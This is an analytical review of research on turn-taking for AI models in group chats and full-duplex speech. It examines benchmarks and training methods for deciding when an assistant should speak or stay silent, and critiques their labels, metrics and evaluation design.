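In *Multi-Party Chat*, Wei, Shuster and colleagues (2023) treated silence as an output that a model could learn from recorded conversations. Their dataset, MultiLIGHT, contains 10,917 text conversations in which three crowdworkers play characters in a fantasy world. Workers could post at any time. Exactly one of the three posts after each message, so silence is the right choice for a character two thirds of the time.

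The researchers trained a model with 2.7 billion parameters to generate, for a given character, either a silence token or that character's next message. When trained on the unaltered data, the model tended to collapse to silence. To counter this, they used *silence dropout*, discarding a fraction of the silent examples before training. Discarding half of them leaves equal numbers of silent and speaking examples, but the model switched from always silent to never silent only at a dropout of about 0.9, where silent examples make up a sixth of what remains. Greedy decoding probably explains why so much dropout was needed, because it favours a single silence token over the many possible opening words.

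Wei and colleagues scored this design by running a copy of the model for each character and using the outputs to predict who would post next. If exactly one copy produced a message, they predicted its character. If several or none did, they predicted the character whose copy gave silence the lowest probability. The best accuracy was 36.5%, barely above the 33.3% for guessing. A version of the same base model that generated the next speaker's name and then the message reached 49.5%. A much smaller model, with 400 million parameters, generated only the name and reached 54.4%.

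The paper attributes this result to accumulated errors, since all three copies have to be right at once. That is partly supported by the arithmetic, because three independent copies that are each right 70% of the time would all be right in only 34% of cases. But it can't be the whole explanation. At the extremes of dropout, all the copies make the same choice, and the tie-break decides every case by comparing their silence probabilities. If those probabilities had contained much information about whose turn it was, accuracy should have been well above chance there, but it stayed close to a third at every level of dropout.

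The model therefore seems to have learned little about turn-taking from its silence token, no matter how the researchers combined the copies. One plausible reason is that each copy considered its own character in isolation, while a model that generates a name has to compare the three candidates. Like each copy, an assistant in a real group controls only its own participation, and it must still judge whether somebody else is about to answer.

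### A decision at every pause

*Speak or Stay Silent* (Bhagtani, Anand and colleagues, 2026) tests that judgment directly and on a much larger scale. Its benchmark has 120,160 decision points from three sources: the AMI corpus of four-person design meetings (11,900), scripts of the television comedy *Friends* (8,970), and earnings calls, where company executives present results and take analysts' questions (99,290). At each point, a model reads the conversation up to the end of an utterance and answers "speak" or "silent" in the role of a participant other than the speaker.

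The researchers sort the cases into four categories. In *explicit address*, somebody calls on the participant, as when Monica asks Joey what he would do if he were omnipotent. In *contextual intervention*, nobody names the participant, but he is already part of the exchange and speaks next, as Joey does when Phoebe brushes off his complaint about a broken arrangement. In *no reference*, the participant is a bystander, as when Rachel asks Ross about the position of a couch and Phoebe stays silent. In *referenced but not addressed*, others mention the participant without speaking to him. If Ana wrote to Chloe "Ben has the tickets", Ben would see his name but have no reason to answer.

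Eight models took the test zero-shot, that is, with instructions but no training on the task. The best result was a balanced accuracy of 64.45%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro on earnings calls. GPT-5.2 scored between 55% and 59% on the three corpora, and the six open models between 43% and 56%. Some of these scores are below the 50% of a coin toss. Most of the models leaned strongly towards speaking. On *Friends*, Qwen3-8B spoke at 89% of the moments when its character had stayed silent and missed only 9% of the moments when the character had spoken. (These rates, and those below, follow from the accuracies in the four categories and the number of test cases in each.)

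Gemini's errors depended on the material, so testing it on only one of these corpora would be misleading. In the meetings, it had a false interruption rate of 21% and a missed intervention rate of 57%. On *Friends*, with the same instructions, the rates were 60% and 19%.

The instructions may explain some of the models' talkativeness. They list nine situations that call for speech and four that call for silence. One of the nine is a question to the whole group, if the participant belongs to it. In a four-person meeting, all three listeners should then speak, but at most one of them actually spoke next, so a model that followed the instructions would be wrong for at least two of the three. Another is any moment when a backchannel such as "uh-huh" would be natural, although the researchers had removed backchannels from the data. Giving the instructions twice changed balanced accuracy by at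 most three points. Bhagtani and colleagues take this as evidence that the models lacked the ability and had not just overlooked the instructions. It could equally mean that the models followed instructions that fit the labels badly.

#### What fine-tuning changed

Supervised fine-tuning greatly improved five of the six open models, raising their scores to between 58% and 73%. The paper's headline gain is 23 points, for Mistral-7B on the meetings, but Qwen3-4B gained 27 points on earnings calls. Each training batch contained equal shares of the four categories, which kept any one from dominating. None of the five models stopped speaking entirely, but they all spoke much less often.

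| Model and corpus | False interruption rate, before → after | Missed intervention rate, before → after | Balanced accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, meetings | 87% → 20% | 15% → 35% | 48.9% → 72.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, *Friends* | 89% → 24% | 9% → 37% | 50.7% → 69.3% |

Almost all of the extra misses were contextual interventions, which include unprompted remarks such as the correction about the museum. After training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on these fell from 87% to 48%, though it still answered every time somebody addressed its character. This loss is worrying because an assistant that speaks only when called is not much of an advance on one with a wake word.

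Some of the improvement might have been possible without training the model. A model that strongly favours speaking can score near 50% even if its probabilities separate cases that call for speech from those that call for silence fairly well, because it applies the wrong threshold. Adding a constant to the score of one answer, tuned on held-out conversations, would have shown how much of the 23-point gain was new skill. Bhagtani and colleagues compare only the models' final answers.

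The 23-point gain also came without reasoning, from models trained to output only the decision, although the paper's abstract credits "reasoning traces", sentences that justify the decision. The researchers tested the traces on only one model and corpus, Qwen2.5-7B on *Friends*, where balanced accuracy rose from 66.6% to 68.5%. With about 900 test cases, that difference could easily be chance. Changing the size of the trained adapter (the small set of added weights that fine-tuning adjusts) moved the score by more, from 65.2% to 68.5%.

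There is reason to expect little from traces made this way, because another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote them after receiving the correct answer and could justify whatever the participant had done. In one example from the paper, Chandler urges Joey, by name, to work something out faster, and Joey gasps but says nothing. According to the trace, the remark is directed at Joey, but his silence is justified because it lets Chandler continue. Nobody could have known that Chandler would continue when Joey had to decide whether to speak.

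The exception among the six was gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that reasons at length before answering. Fine-tuning raised its score by four points on the meetings and by less than one on each of the other corpora. On the earnings calls it finished at 49.7%, no better than chance. Bhagtani and colleagues suggest that the adapter trained the model to produce the answer format without changing the reasoning behind the answer. This explanation is reasonable but untested, and the model was also trained with a shorter limit on conversation history than the others. It was the only such reasoning model in the experiment, so the failure may have little to do with reasoning models in general.

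The results for the other five may be inflated by overlap between training and test data. The paper describes dividing the decision points into training and test sets by category, but does not mention keeping whole conversations together. If neighbouring moments from one scene ended up in both sets, a training example taken one utterance after a test case would contain the answer to that case. One model trained on all three corpora together averaged 71.7%, which Bhagtani and colleagues read as a sign that the skill transfers between settings. But all three settings were in its training data, so transfer to a new kind of conversation remains untested.

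### Three readers of the same scripts

To find out how hard the task is, Bhagtani and colleagues gave three people 360 of the *Friends* cases, with the same text the models had received. The human readers averaged 63.75% balanced accuracy, and the best reached 66.1%. They were right in 83% of the cases of explicit address, but in only 27.67% of those labelled "referenced but not addressed". Agreement between readers, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), averaged 0.49 across the three pairs.

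Random guessing on a two-way choice would score about 50%, so a score of 27.67% is too low to come from confusion. The three readers mostly thought the character should speak when the script gave the next line to someone else. The table subtracts each accuracy from 100% to show how often each reader answered "speak".

| Situation in the script | Three readers | Gemini 3.1 Pro, zero-shot | Qwen3-8B, zero-shot | Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned |
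|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addressed, and spoke next | 83% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Involved but not addressed, and spoke next | 79% | 81% | 87% | 48% |
| "Referenced but not addressed", and stayed silent | 72% | 66% | 94% | 26% |
| Bystander, and stayed silent | 22% | 13% | 57% | 8% |

The readers hardly distinguished the two middle rows. They wanted the character to speak in 79% of the cases where he did and in 72% of the cases where he didn't. The category names distinguish being in a conversation from being mentioned in one, yet the Joey example is in the third row even though Chandler is plainly talking to him. The heading over that example describes the category more loosely, as a participant who is part of the interaction and does not take the next turn. By that description, the two middle rows differ mainly in whether the character spoke next, which is what the readers had to guess.

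This matters a lot for the *Friends* results, because 88% of the silent cases in that corpus belong to the third row, compared with about 63% in the readers' sample. If the readers had been given the same mixture as the models, their balanced accuracy would have been about 57% instead of 64%. Gemini scored 60.5% on that mixture without any training, and its pattern of answers is very close to the readers'. Bhagtani and colleagues count this among the zero-shot failures, but on *Friends*, at least, Gemini's answers look more like ordinary human judgment, scored as wrong because they differ from the script.

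The fine-tuned model does separate the middle rows, at 48% and 26%. It may have picked up real cues that the readers overlooked. It could also have learned how the series' writers distribute lines, because it trained on thousands of cases from the same series. A reader with no practice wouldn't know those patterns. We can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

### What a next-speaker label can bear

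The label is most reliable when someone has selected the next speaker, because what happened is then usually what should have happened. The high scores on explicit address are therefore good evidence that models can learn to detect when someone calls on them.

When a speaker doesn't select who should reply, the label depends on who happens to answer first. Suppose a manager asks three colleagues whether the deadline is realistic. All three have an opinion, but only one answers. The benchmark then contains one "speak" and two "silent" labels for nearly the same situation, and a model could get all three right only by luck. The errors that remain after the best possible training therefore don't measure how well the model judges when to speak.

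People also decide whether to speak partly based on what they have to say. *Response-conditioned Turn-taking Prediction* (2023) makes this point and describes many places for a change of speaker as "highly optional". It extends the 2020 model by giving it the intended reply along with the conversation before it predicts whether to take the turn. A transcript doesn't include what silent participants might have said, so it can't show whether they had nothing to add or had an excellent remark and no chance to make it.

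The problem is worse for an assistant, since it would have different knowledge and a different role from anyone in the recording. In a recording of the three friends' chat without an assistant, nobody corrects Chloe about the museum, so every label at that point rewards a model for going along with the plan or keeping quiet, even though an assistant should correct her. The train question causes the opposite error, because a model playing Ben would learn to answer it when the assistant shouldn't. Wang and colleagues instead take their labels from participants' own preferences about an agent's contributions.

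#### The missing silences

The benchmark has a much smaller share of silent cases than recorded conversation does. Bhagtani and colleagues say that each utterance yields one decision point for every participant who was not speaking. A four-person meeting therefore yields three cases per utterance, of which at most one can be labelled "speak". Yet 50.5% of the meeting cases carry that label, and the earnings calls contain exactly 49,645 cases of each kind. The researchers must have dropped most of the silent cases, perhaps when they removed duplicate contexts, since all the listeners at one moment share the same context.

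Fukuda, Kano and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction* that the speaker changed after 63.7% of utterances in ten AMI meetings. Divided among three listeners, this makes speaking right for each listener at about 21% of decision points. An assistant should presumably talk less than a full member of the team, and in Nama and colleagues' generated test set, speaking is right at 13% of decision points.

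Balanced accuracy does not reflect how often a conversation calls for speech, which affects the share of a model's remarks that are unwanted. In the meetings, the fine-tuned Mistral-7B spoke at 65% of the moments that called for speech and at 20% of the others. Out of 100 decision points split evenly between the two kinds, it would make about 32 wanted contributions and 10 unwanted ones. If only 13 of the 100 called for speech, it would make about 8 wanted contributions and 18 unwanted ones, so about two thirds of its remarks would be unwanted while its balanced accuracy stayed at 72%.

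#### Matching the record and matching people

Wei and colleagues tested whether models that predict the next speaker better also make for better conversations. Live raters each chatted with two characters played by models. In some chats, the team's best next-speaker model, which had 54.4% accuracy, decided whose turn it was, and in others the software chose at random. The raters showed no clear preference for the trained version, but an improved model for writing the messages raised the overall rating from 2.5 to 3.8 out of 5. The researchers suspect that who talks next hardly matters in open-ended role-play, provided the message makes sense. A tense budget meeting might well be different. The set-up also required somebody to speak at every turn, so the raters never experienced a well-judged silence.

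*MPCEval* (2026) scores a predicted next speaker by whether the conversation so far justifies the choice, rather than by whether it matches the record. It uses signs such as a direct mention of the person's name, how often and how recently they have taken part, and how well the topic suits them. This is an improvement because several people can be acceptable choices at the same moment. But these measures favour whoever has been talking, so an assistant that rightly stays quiet would score lower the longer it does so.

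Bhagtani and colleagues conclude that their best trained models match or exceed human balanced accuracy. The scores support this, even before the correction for the mixture of cases. However, the human baseline comes from three readers guessing where a scriptwriter put the next line. The people who took part in a conversation would score 100% on such a test by definition, because their behaviour is the answer key. A model that matches the readers predicts a transcript about as well as an outsider can, but it could still annoy the people it talks with.

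The same difficulty appears outside comedy scripts. Fukuda and colleagues showed people video and sound from two AMI meetings and asked them to name the likely next speaker after each utterance. The raters' F1 was only about 60%, and text-only language models did better. The raters were not native speakers of English, which may have held them back. But people in a pilot study had often struggled to choose one name, so the researchers let both people and models give several. Even trained annotators with access to the complete AMI meetings agreed only moderately on who was being addressed in each remark, with a Krippendorff's alpha (another measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.45 to 0.56.

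## Tests of whether full-duplex speech models wait and ignore

A recording shows who spoke next, but often not whether somebody else should have. Researchers who test speech models can avoid much of this doubt by playing a model audio in which a reply would plainly be wrong, such as a speaker hesitating in mid-sentence, and checking whether it talks. A model can pass such a test by never speaking, so a silence score means little without a second score for the moments that call for speech.

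### Takeover at pauses and after finished turns

Many later papers build on a measure that Lin, Lian and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Full-Duplex-Bench*. They count a *takeover* whenever a model produces anything other than silence or a backchannel, and they define a backchannel as speech that lasts less than one second and has fewer than two words. The "Got it." that the *Duplex-MPE* judge accepted would be a takeover because it has two words. The *takeover rate* is the share of test clips with a takeover.

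On clips where the user has only paused, the takeover rate is the false interruption rate, so lower is better. On clips where the user has finished speaking, it is one minus the missed intervention rate, so higher is better.

Both kinds of clip come from CANDOR, a collection of recorded video calls. In 216 clips the speaker pauses for 0.4 to 1.0 seconds and carries on, and in 119 the speaker finishes and the other person replies within 0.4 seconds. The table shows the results converted into the two error rates.

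| System | False interruption rate | Missed intervention rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| dGSLM | 94% | 3% | 52% |
| Moshi | 98% | 6% | 48% |
| Freeze-Omni | 48% | 66% | 43% |
| Gemini Live (early 2025) | 31% | 35% | 67% |

Moshi and dGSLM, an early model that generates speech without using text, talked in nearly every clip. Freeze-Omni took over at 48% of the pauses and only 34% of the finished turns, so it was more likely to speak when it shouldn't. Lin and colleagues credit its separate turn-taking module with handling pauses better. The module made the system quieter, but these figures don't show that it could tell a pause from the end of a turn. Only Gemini Live distinguished the two clearly better than chance.

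Newer models can still fail as Moshi does, by speaking when the user has only paused. *D2* (2026), which turns half-duplex speech models into full-duplex ones, reports that a version of Qwen3-Omni that processes audio in 160-millisecond chunks replied to every finished turn but stayed silent at only 19% of the synthetic pauses. Using 1,040-millisecond chunks raised that to 62%, probably because a longer chunk more often includes the user's next words. It also raised the average delay before a reply from 0.54 to 1.38 seconds.

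*Talking Turns* (Arora, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested live conversation instead of fixed clips. Eleven people, mostly the researchers and their colleagues, talked for about four hours in total with Moshi and about four with a conventional system built around a voice activity detector. The conventional system started speaking at 37.1% of the user's pauses and Moshi at 32.7%. People did so at 15.9% of pauses in one collection of phone calls and at 32.9% in other recordings, so the rate alone doesn't show that either system spoke too often.

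To judge the timing, Arora and colleagues trained a model on human phone calls to predict, every 40 milliseconds, what would happen next. Measured against these predictions, Moshi failed to take a turn when it should have in 2.21% of all decisions and interrupted wrongly in 2.09%. On many of the measures, however, agreement between the model's predictions and what people did was below 80%. Arora and colleagues suggest reducing both errors by making Moshi's end-of-padding token more likely when the user pauses and less likely while the user talks, although the first change would also cause more interruptions at pauses where the user means to continue.

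### Waiting and ignoring in DuplexAct

*DuplexAct*, published by Dong and colleagues in October 2026, separately tests two reasons for an assistant to stay silent: *Wait*, where the user still holds the floor, and *Ignore*, where the speech is irrelevant to the assistant. The benchmark has 4,691 test cases covering eight actions, and the researchers ran 14 models on *Wait* and *Ignore*.

The 600 Wait cases come from recordings of casual talk, meetings, customer service and interviews. The user pauses within a sentence in a third of them, pauses between sentences in another third, and talks without a break in the rest. The pauses last 0.2 to 1.0 seconds. A model passes if it says nothing longer than three words during the pause or, if there is no pause, during the whole time the user is talking.

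GPT-5.4 wrote the dialogues for all 400 Ignore cases, and a speech synthesiser voiced them. Half contain background speech. For example, while the user talks about relaxing in a park, a more distant voice reminds somebody about a frisbee. In the other half, the user briefly speaks to someone else. For example, a customer describing a sofa asks Nadia to hold a water bottle, then continues, mentioning a narrow doorway. The side remark is in the user's own voice, made quieter and more muffled as if the user had turned away. A model passes if it says no more than three words during the distraction.

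These labels are more reliable than those from next-speaker tests. Five raters checked each case in a 10% sample, and a majority accepted the label in 56 of 60 Wait cases and all 40 Ignore cases.

The median model kept quiet in 94.0% of Wait cases and 75.4% of Ignore cases. Dong and colleagues also report a follow-through score, for which GPT-5.4 judges the model's later reply. After a Wait, the reply must use something the user went on to say, and after an Ignore, it must be free of the distraction. The score includes only cases in which the model had stayed silent at the right moment.

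| Model | Wait: silent | Wait: follow-through | Ignore: silent | Ignore: follow-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 99.8% | 95.7% | 93.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 98.0% | 85.4% | 79.0% | 81.3% |
| Grok Voice | 99.2% | 74.3% | 98.5% | 75.4% |
| Moshi | 82.2% | 45.6% | 32.5% | 89.2% |
| Mini-Omni2 | 8.7% | 32.7% | 11.8% | 2.1% |

GPT-Realtime-2.1 failed one of 600 Wait cases. At the other end, Mini-Omni2, a small open model from 2024, talked through almost everything. Moshi usually waited but responded to two out of three distractions.

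#### Background voices and side remarks

The two kinds of distraction gave very different results, which the overall Ignore score hides.

| Model | Silent during background speech | Silent during a side remark | Later reply free of background speech | Later reply free of the side remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 92.0% | 95.0% | 94.6% | 53.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 94.0% | 64.0% | 95.2% | 60.9% |
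| Grok Voice | 99.5% | 97.5% | 99.5% | 50.8% |
| Moshi | 43.0% | 22.0% | 89.5% | 88.6% |
| Mini-Omni2 | 2.0% | 21.5% | 0% | 2.3% |

A different, fainter voice is a strong clue that somebody else is talking. A side remark comes in the user's own voice, so a model has to rely more on its meaning. Gemini's success rate was 30 points lower for side remarks than for other people's voices. GPT-Realtime-2.1 and Grok Voice stayed silent during both kinds of speech, but in about half of the side-remark cases where they did so, their later reply repeated the remark, answered it or was influenced by it.

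This would make sense if the models were waiting for the user to finish rather than ignoring the distraction. The distraction always falls in the middle of the user's turn, so a model that holds back until the turn ends will pass the silence test. It may then respond to the whole turn, including the side remark. For example, it might add biscuits to a shopping list because the user shouted about them while dictating it. GPT-Realtime-2.1 both stayed silent during the side remark and left it out of its reply in 51% of cases, compared with about 50% for Grok Voice, 39% for Gemini and about 20% for Moshi.

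Moshi scores higher than the commercial models on follow-through for Ignore, but this is probably misleading. The judge checks only whether the distraction got into the reply, so a reply that uses nothing the user said would also pass. After waiting correctly, Moshi used what the user went on to say less than half the time. FLM-Audio, another open model, kept distractions out of 87.5% of its replies but used the user's continuing speech in only 18.3% of Wait cases.

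A model in a group conversation also shouldn't discard everything others say to each other. In *Duplex-MPE*, speech between other participants can supply the context for a later request or settle one that somebody has already made to the assistant, so the model should remember that speech while staying silent. For example, it may need to remember a colleague's remark that the deadline has moved, though it can safely forget talk about a frisbee in the park.

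#### How long the model has to wait

Moshi interrupted 98% of the pauses in *Full-Duplex-Bench*, but only 10% of those within sentences and 18.5% of those between sentences in *DuplexAct*. Both benchmarks draw on CANDOR, so most of this gap probably comes from the scoring. *Full-Duplex-Bench* scores whether a model waits for the turn to end. *DuplexAct* counts only speech that overlaps the pause itself, and excuses remarks of up to three words. *M3-DuplexBench* (2026) also scores only the pause itself. Pause-handling scores from different benchmarks are therefore not comparable.

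The narrow window favours slow systems. Suppose a user pauses for 0.8 seconds, and a model wrongly treats the turn as over but needs 1.2 seconds to start talking. It passes the silence test for Wait and then talks over the user. The follow-through score may catch this if the reply ignores the rest of the turn, but it doesn't penalise the overlap. Some of the near-perfect Wait scores may therefore be partly due to slow responses.

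### What a model that never speaks would score

A program that outputs nothing would score 100% for silence on both Wait and Ignore, beating all 14 models, whose highest scores were 99.8% on Wait and 99.0% on Ignore. It would fail the follow-through score for Wait, which requires a reply. The rule for Ignore is less clear, because an empty reply is free of the distraction, but the judge is also instructed to answer "no" when the evidence is insufficient.

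The simplest check is *Take Turn*, where the user has finished or nearly finished and the model should start a real reply. The mute program would score zero. The four closed models scored between 27.5% and 41.3%, and these low scores mostly reflect strict time limits. The check has three kinds of case.

| Model | Reply due within 0.5 seconds | Reply due within 3 seconds | Reply due from 1 second before the end to 0.5 seconds after | All Take Turn cases |
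|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 0% | 76.0% | 6.5% | 27.5% |
| Grok Voice | 0.5% | 84.5% | 6.0% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 0% | 96.5% | 18.5% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash-Realtime | 0% | 97.5% | 26.5% | 41.3% |

These models usually reply within three seconds, but they met the half-second limit only once in 800 attempts, so they are slow by human standards. The judge found that 79% to 83% of their timely replies addressed what the user wanted. Moshi scored 36.2% on Take Turn overall, in the same range as the closed models, but only 19.4% of its timely replies addressed what the user wanted.

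From the top row to the bottom, Take Turn scores rise while Wait scores fall, from 99.8% to 99.2%, 98.0% and 89.3%. Differences in caution would produce this pattern even if all four models were equally good at recognising the end of a turn. Four models are too few to establish that caution is the explanation, but GPT-Realtime-2.1's lead on Wait is weak evidence of better judgment because it also missed almost a quarter of the three-second cases.

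BayLing-Duplex seems to reply very late rather than not at all. It kept quiet in 92.8% of Wait cases, and in the cases that allowed three seconds for a reply, it replied in time in only 12%. These results alone could suggest collapse to silence, because a fixed response window scores a late reply the same as no reply. But *D2* lists the model as replying to 85.7% of finished turns in *Full-Duplex-Bench*, after an average of 5.57 seconds.

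#### Two numbers for the same system

*TurnBench*, by Eskimez, Kumar and colleagues, avoids part of the problem by reporting both how many real turn endings a system detects and how many pauses it mistakes for endings. The benchmark, from the voice-assistant company Sesame, uses 30 hours of studio conversations in which three annotators marked the ends of turns and the pauses within them. Its ranking excludes systems whose false-positive rate is too high, so a system cannot win by responding to every pause.

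OpenAI's two detectors show why both numbers are necessary. The silence-based version found 95.5% of the endings but also fired at 52.5% of the pauses. The semantic version would look excellent if judged on pauses alone, since it fired at only 1.8% of them, but it found only 30.3% of the endings. Moshi mistook only 4.4% of the pauses for endings, but this is weak evidence in its favour because it caught only 23.3% of the endings. A voice activity projection model, which forecasts who will be audible over the next two seconds, found 84.5% of the endings and fired at 5.5% of the pauses. A system can therefore score well on both, at least on clean recordings of two people.

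#### Silence on instruction

Another way to separate judgment from habit is to change the model's instructions but not the audio. In *Instruct-FD*, Tang, Ma and colleagues (2026) told six systems to listen silently until the user had clearly finished. They also ran the same conversations without that instruction and had a language model judge how well the systems' behavior matched it in both versions.

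| System | Followed the instruction to listen | Change caused by the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Fun-Audio-Chat | 90.7% | −2.2 points |
| Gemini Live | 72.4% | +3.5 points |
| PersonaPlex | 66.7% | +5.8 points |
| MiniCPM-o | 59.6% | +10.6 points |
| Moshi | 12.8% | +1.9 points |
| Freeze-Omni | 7.1% | −1.0 points |

Only MiniCPM-o's change was statistically significant. Fun-Audio-Chat's excellent score reflected its default behaviour, since it was at least as quiet without being asked to be quiet.

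Tang and colleagues also tested some conversations twice, with opposite instructions. When the user said something false, Gemini passed every case if told to listen and none if told to interrupt and correct the error. When the user said something that called for a safety warning, it passed 95.8% of cases if told to listen and none if told to interrupt. Gemini's silence in these conversations shows no sign of a decision about whether the user needed correcting, although an interruption that came too late would also have counted as a failure.

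### When silence is an acceptable answer

All these benchmarks apply a fixed rule that a model should stay silent during a pause and speak after a finished turn. Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) argue in *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure* that the second half of this rule is often wrong. Someone who asks "Who knows why I bother?" has finished a turn but may not want a reply. Overlap isn't always a fault either, because people welcome a backchannel or an urgent clarification before they have finished. On this view, whether a response is right depends on what the speaker was trying to do.

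The benchmark contains 9,728 moments from two-person conversations, some of them synthetic. At least three annotators assigned each moment one of six intents and rated whether silence would be acceptable. The average ratings differ widely.

| What the speaker is doing | Acceptability of silence |
|---|---|
| Seeking an immediate answer | 5% |
| Asking for a considered answer | 40% |
| Inviting a brief contribution, such as a backchannel | 45% |
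| Abandoning the turn | 50% |
| Making a rhetorical remark | 85% |
| Holding the floor | 90% |

The score compares the moment at which a model starts to speak with the times at which people would. Let H(t) be the estimated probability that a person would have responded by time t, measured from the end of the speaker's words, and let y be the time at which the model starts. The expression 1[y ≤ t] is 1 once the model has started and 0 before that. The timing score is

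1 − ∫ w(t) × (H(t) − 1[y ≤ t])² dt / ∫ w(t) dt,

where t runs from two seconds before the end to five seconds after, and the weight w(t) is largest at the times when people typically respond to that intent. If the annotators disagree about the intent, H(t) blends the curves for the intents they chose.

When the speaker is holding the floor, H(t) never rises above 0.10, so the penalty at any instant is at most 0.10² = 0.01 for a silent model and at least 0.90² = 0.81 for one that has started talking. When a question needs an immediate answer, H(t) climbs to 0.95, and the penalty for continued silence eventually reaches 0.95², or about 0.90. A reply at the wrong time receives a penalty between these extremes, so the method can distinguish a slightly late answer from no answer.

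The best of 11 systems, gpt-realtime-2, scored 0.47 overall, and people scored 0.86. The systems came closest to people on questions that needed an immediate answer and did badly where a slower response or none was appropriate. After rhetorical remarks, people stayed silent 74% of the time, the best closed model 24%, and the open models less than 4%. People responded within a second to 78% of the questions that needed an immediate answer but to only 12% of those that needed a considered one. Moshi responded within a second in 95% to 97% of cases, whatever the intent. When Shamsaie and Modarressi ranked the systems, Moshi's speed put it second on the older *Full-Duplex-Bench* measures, but it came tenth on their own measures.

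They also included a policy of never responding. It scored 0.18 overall, below every real system, but 0.42 on pause handling alone, ahead of all seven open models. A test consisting only of pauses therefore favours a system that never responds, even when the silence score is carefully designed.

Across 88 combinations of system and condition, the new scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 with human judgments, compared with 0.46 for the older measures. Giving the older pass-or-fail scoring access to the speaker's intent raised its correlation only to 0.62, so much of the improvement comes from the continuous timing score.

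The scores of 0.47 for models and 0.86 for people probably overstate the gap between them. The annotators saw how the human conversation continued before they labelled the speaker's intent, and the human score comes from those same continuations. Knowing that the listener said nothing may have made it easier to label a remark rhetorical. The expected share of silence also comes from ratings of whether silence was *acceptable*, and people can accept a silence when they would have preferred a reply. For rhetorical remarks, the ratings averaged 85%, but listeners stayed silent only 74% of the time. These problems affect the size of the gap more than its direction, since a model that answers nearly every rhetorical remark clearly replies too often.

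The right amount of silence also depends on the speaker. Shamsaie and Modarressi gave each system a profile of the speaker's habits, including typical pauses and tolerance for silence, then swapped it for one describing opposite habits. People's timing differed substantially between such speakers, but no system's score changed by more than 0.01. Even if users told the system their habits, someone who needs long pauses to think would get practically the same timing as someone who expects an instant reply.

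## Training on generated group chats

Recordings of people talking don't show when an assistant should speak, because no assistant took part in them. Developers would rather train on group chats in which an assistant stays quiet most of the time and speaks when it has something worth adding. Hardly any such chats exist, since few assistants behave that way yet and people seldom let researchers publish their private conversations. Several teams have therefore used language models to write the chats, including the assistant's silences. This gives them as many labeled examples of speaking or staying silent as their budget allows, but the labels reflect only when the model had the assistant speak, which may not be when it should.

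### Scripts built around one intervention

Patel and colleagues published the first large collection of this kind, DiscussLLM, in August 2025. They started from questions posted on Yahoo! Answers. In the first stage, Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, turned each question into a scenario with a group of people who might discuss it and one of five ways for an assistant to help: correcting a factual error, defining a concept, supplying data, identifying a source, or drawing together and reframing what people have said.

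In the second stage, the same model wrote the conversation between two to six people and an assistant named Nexus. The prompt required a remark that would give Nexus a clear reason to speak, exactly one message from Nexus, and natural reactions afterwards. In one script, about why the American emergency number is 911, one person has heard that it comes from the Titanic's distress signal and another agrees. Nexus corrects them, and a third person thanks it.

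At all other turns, the right output is a silence token, the character ">". The researchers trained two designs on the resulting 88,000 samples, minus a held-out test set. The end-to-end design uses a single Llama 3 8B model to generate either the silence token or a reply. Its training counts only errors on the silence token and on Nexus's words, so the model doesn't learn to imitate the people in the chat. The other design puts a small classifier, RoBERTa, in front of a separate model that writes the replies.

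The end-to-end model kept quiet at 96.6% of the turns that called for silence, compared with 93.2% for the classifier and 81.7% for an untrained Llama 3 8B. The two trained designs predicted the wording of the scripted replies about equally well. The classifier needed 0.47 gigabytes of graphics memory, and the end-to-end model needed 15.47. Patel and colleagues did not report how often either design missed Nexus's cue, and a program that stayed silent throughout by printing ">" at every turn would have scored 100% on their timing measure.

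### Speaking in a role

How much an assistant should say also depends on its role in the group. The chair of a meeting has to speak at many moments when a note-taker should not. *Adaptive Turn-Taking for Real-time Multi-Party Voice Agents* (Mitra, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) presents ModeratorLM, a voice agent from Amazon that reads a description of its role before the conversation starts. It receives audio in chunks of 0.5 to 3 seconds, along with a transcript that names the speakers. After each chunk, it outputs a control token and a written reply if it is going to speak, and nothing if it is staying silent.

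For training, another Amazon model generated about 75,000 conversations among three to six speakers, and a speech synthesiser voiced them. The assistant plays one of 125 roles, such as a soft-spoken literature student who prefers listening to speaking. A second version, ModeratorLM-Think, writes out its reasoning before it decides. The researchers also trained a baseline on the same conversations without the role descriptions.

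They tested all of these on newly generated conversations with unseen roles and a different scriptwriting model, and on NOTSOFAR-1, a set of real meetings with about four speakers each. The missed intervention rates in the table are one minus the recall they report.

| System | Real meetings: false interruptions | Real meetings: missed interventions | Generated talk: false interruptions | Generated talk: missed interventions |
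|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | 66% | 90% | 47% | 66% |
| Baseline without roles | 5% | 67% | 14% | 52% |
| ModeratorLM | 1% | 49% | 5% | 43% |
| ModeratorLM-Think | 1% | 26% | 3% | 18% |

The skill learned from scripts carried over to real recordings, which is the most encouraging result here. But even a false interruption rate of 1% per chunk would be noticeable. An hour of talk contains roughly 2,000 chunks, so the assistant would wrongly interrupt about 20 times.

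The gain from roles is harder to judge. Nobody in the real meetings was an assistant, so the researchers chose the participant who behaved most like one and then generated a role description for that person. If the description drew on the recording, it may have revealed how talkative the person was, which the baseline had no hint of. Giving the model a wrong role for the same meeting would have shown how much the description mattered. Mitra and colleagues show that the reasoning version responds differently as an "authoritative" and as a "non-intrusive" news anchor, but only in one example.

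The plain ModeratorLM had also learned to treat a short audio chunk as a cue to speak. In one test, the researchers cut the audio into fixed two-second chunks, and misses on generated talk fell from 43% to 22%. A cut always fell where the assistant's turn began, so the last chunk before it was usually shorter than the rest. In live use, nobody knows in advance where to make that cut. ModeratorLM-Think hardly changed under the same test, which counts in its favour. But it also started from a different base model, so its reasoning may not fully explain its lower miss rate.

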